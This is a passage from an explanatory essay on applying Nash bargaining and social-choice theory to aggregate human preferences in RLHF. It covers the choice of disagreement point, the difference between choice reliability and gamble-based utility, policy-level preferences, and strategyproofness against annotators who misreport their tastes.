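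log(C₀ + v) ≈ log C₀ + v/C₀,

so maximizing the product of the values is nearly the same as maximizing their sum.

Zhong and colleagues' simulation, introduced earlier, shows how much this can matter. It has three clusters of parties, three kinds of prompt and nine possible answers. Three specialist answers each please one cluster, a fourth is a compromise, four are worth 0 to everyone, and the last is worth about −1 to everyone. Zhong and colleagues set C₀ to 8.5. Their reward table implies that the Nash choice gives each cluster its favourite answer for one kind of prompt, and that the three clusters' average rewards are about 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58.

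Setting C₀ = 1 puts the zero at the worst answer, and the same policy still wins, so 8.5 happens to do no harm. But with C₀ = 100, the winning policy gives the first cluster its favourite answer for every prompt. The averages become 3.33, −0.42 and −0.58, so two thirds of the parties get less than a neutral answer would give them.

### Trading one prompt for another

The simulation also compares the algorithm with two pooled reward models. One counts every choice equally, and the other gives every party the same total weight. Both still had a clear shortfall in Nash welfare when each party had made at least 3,000 choices.

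Annotators always compare an answer with the worst one. Across all parties, the compromise wins 84% of these comparisons, and each specialist answer wins about 74%. With enough data, both pooled models therefore choose the compromise for every prompt, which gives the clusters 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Giving each cluster its preferred answer on one kind of prompt is better for two clusters and equally good for the third. A pooled model can't find this trade because it doesn't record that different parties prefer different specialist answers.

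Nash welfare improves by only about 0.06 on a base of 9.17, partly because C₀ makes up most of the total. With the worst answer as the disagreement point, the geometric mean of the gains rises by about 3%, from 1.66 to 1.72. The algorithm's policies also had higher average welfare and were better for the worst-off party than those of the pooled model that counted every choice equally.

The conditions favour the algorithm because rewards are exactly linear in the known features and people within each cluster have almost the same tastes. Zhong and colleagues also checked the size of the confidence sets against the parties' true weights, which a developer wouldn't know.

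### Choosing reliably and accepting a gamble

All these calculations treat a lottery between two policies as worth the probability-weighted average of their utilities. Nash's utilities have this property because they come from choices among gambles, but Bradley–Terry utilities come from how reliably a person chooses one option over another and may lack it.

The idea that reliability can measure utility goes back to the 1950s. Debreu (1958) gave conditions under which choice probabilities determine a utility scale where a larger difference always means a more reliable choice. Only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. A year later, Luce used axioms to derive a value for each option that explains an individual's choice probabilities, and Shirali and colleagues cite the Bradley–Terry model as an example. Such a scale is cardinal, but the derivation doesn't connect it with gambles.

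Reliability also depends on how easy the options are to compare. Suppose Mara reads a good answer, a copy of it with a spelling mistake, and a better answer written quite differently. She picks the good answer over the misspelled copy 99% of the time, because the difference is obvious. She picks the better answer over the good one 75% of the time and over the misspelled copy 76% of the time. If the 99% and 75% measured utility, the spelling mistake would matter about four times as much to her as the difference between the good answer and the better one (log-odds of 4.60 against 1.10). Yet she would be unlikely to risk getting a much worse answer to avoid a spelling mistake.

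Mara's choices don't fit any scale of the kind Debreu described. She picks the good answer over the misspelled copy more reliably than she picks the better answer over that same copy. On such a scale, the good answer would have to rank above the better one, but she prefers the better one. A developer could detect this with repeated comparisons, but few datasets contain them. The problem is most likely when developers make pairs by editing one answer, because small visible changes then produce very reliable choices.

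An example from Kıbrıs shows how much the utility scale can change a bargain. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1, and disagreement is worth zero to both. If their utilities are 1 − t and t, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the candidate's utility is √t instead, the candidate ranks the tariffs in the same order but is averse to risk, and the rule sets the tariff at 1/3. Suppose how reliably the candidate chose the higher of two tariffs depended on their difference in t, while its choices among gambles followed √t. A bargain based on fitted rewards would then set the tariff at 1/2, when Nash's theory prescribes 1/3.

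Some people may find 1/2 fairer, since it isn't obvious why anyone should get less for disliking risk. A developer could therefore use reliability as the measure of utility, but would then lose the justification for averaging. Kıbrıs explains that averaging requires the parties' preferences over lotteries to follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If the utilities don't represent such preferences, the utility of a coin toss between two policies need not be halfway between the utilities of the two policies.

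A chatbot that answers many prompts partly avoids this problem, because it can mix policies with little risk. If it uses one style for half the prompts and another for the rest, each person can be nearly certain of getting both. Using the fitted rewards then requires assuming that a mixture of answers is worth the average of its parts, which a researcher could test by asking people to choose between mixtures.

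Testing with gambles is also simple. Suppose again that Ines's rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. If these are also her utilities for gambles, she should choose B over a coin toss between A and C about half the time. If her utility for B in gambles were only 0.25 and her choices were equally consistent, she would choose it 32% of the time. Thirty independent choices would give a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points, barely enough to start distinguishing the two cases. Similar questions with the disagreement outcome in place of A would also show how large the gains are.

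### From chat answers to policies

Even perfect utilities for single answers might not be utilities for policies. Zhong and colleagues define a party's value for a policy as the average reward of the policy's answers, whereas Nash applied each person's utility more broadly, to an expectation of their whole future environment.

An average misses effects that arise only when a policy repeats a behaviour. Suppose Leo prefers a neutral answer to a politically slanted one by 0.1 and a polished answer to a clumsy one by 0.3. If these preferences add up, a slanted but polished policy is worth 0.2 more to him than a neutral but clumsy one, however many answers it writes. Yet Leo might object strongly to a slanted chatbot that his whole country uses. He may also care about what the chatbot tells other people, such as whether it helps strangers to build weapons. His choices between answers to his own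 questions won't reveal that concern.

Rare prompts with high stakes are another problem. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns a medical emergency, where a good answer is worth 500 units more than a bad one. That gap contributes 0.05 to the difference between two policies' averages. But someone for whom the gap is only 5 picks the good answer 99.3% of the time, so a few choices can't distinguish a gap of 5 from one of 500. If the model estimates 5, the contribution is 0.0005, and a tiny improvement in style would outweigh it.

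Annotators could compare larger units than single answers. Zhong and colleagues extend their theory to choices between whole sequences of actions, which could represent conversations. A developer could also show people twenty answers from each of two policies, or a description of how each policy behaves in emergencies and on political questions. Three candidate policies and a disagreement outcome form only six pairs, so the developer could ask about each pair several times. But each choice would take much more effort, and people might misjudge how a policy they had only read about would affect them.

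### Annotators with a reason to lie

People who know that their choices will be used in a bargain may not answer sincerely. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no annotator can do better by answering as if they had different tastes, whatever the others do. They prove that existing methods for combining individual rewards are not strategyproof.

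In one of their examples, the first annotator values only feature 1 and the second only feature 2. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. The annotators' true utilities are 0.5 and 0.5 for a, and 0.75 and 0 for b, so a utilitarian rule compares sums of 1 and 0.75 and chooses a. If the first annotator instead makes choices as if they disliked feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, their apparent utility for a falls to 0, and the sums become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b. The rule then chooses b, which raises the first annotator's true utility from 0.5 to 0.75.

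The same lie works against Nash's rule with a fixed constant C₀. The apparent products are C₀(C₀ + 0.5) for a and C₀(C₀ + 0.75) for b, so b wins for any positive C₀. Setting both disagreement points to zero doesn't remove the incentive to lie either. If lotteries are allowed, Nash's rule would then choose a coin toss between a and b, which is worth 0.625 to the liar. A similar example shows that MaxMin-RLHF, the egalitarian method of Chakraborty and colleagues, can also be manipulated.

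When Nash's rule uses gains over disagreement, it does prevent the crudest lie, because multiplying all of one's utilities by a constant doesn't change the outcome. Under a utilitarian rule, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one annotator can destroy almost all the welfare by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

Measuring the disagreement point, however, gives the parties a new way to manipulate the bargain. Jana could repeatedly choose the disagreement outcome over policies she actually prefers. If this raised her apparent disagreement utility by 3, her gains from X, Y and Z would seem to be 1, −0.4 and −2. Only X would then seem to benefit both parties, and Jana's true gain would rise from 2.6 to 4. If Leo did the same, no policy would seem to benefit both, and they would get the disagreement outcome, which is worse for each of them than any of the three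 policies.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a fully strategyproof method with k annotators can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule for three or more options must either follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite worth 1, all value the same second choice at almost 1, and value everything else at almost nothing. The second choice gives an average of almost 1, but following one annotator gives about 0.1. Nash's rule would do no better if it had to be strategyproof, because a geometric mean can't exceed the average.

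Their alternative fits weights for each annotator and takes the median weight on each feature, with a pessimistic allowance for error. If three people's weights on warmth are −1, 0.5 and 2, the median is 0.5, and the third person can't raise it by claiming a weight of 100. The method is approximately strategyproof if a policy can vary each feature independently, for example by adding warmth without losing brevity. The possible gain from lying then shrinks as each annotator makes more choices.

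The median resists exaggeration because it ignores the strength of preferences on either side of it. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows, but this requires roughly symmetrical tastes. In the population where 20% of people gain 10 from an answer and 80% lose 1, the median gain is −1 and the mean is +1.2, however many people take part. The method also combines everyone's weights into a single reward function, so it can replace a bargain but can't supply the individual utilities that a bargain needs.
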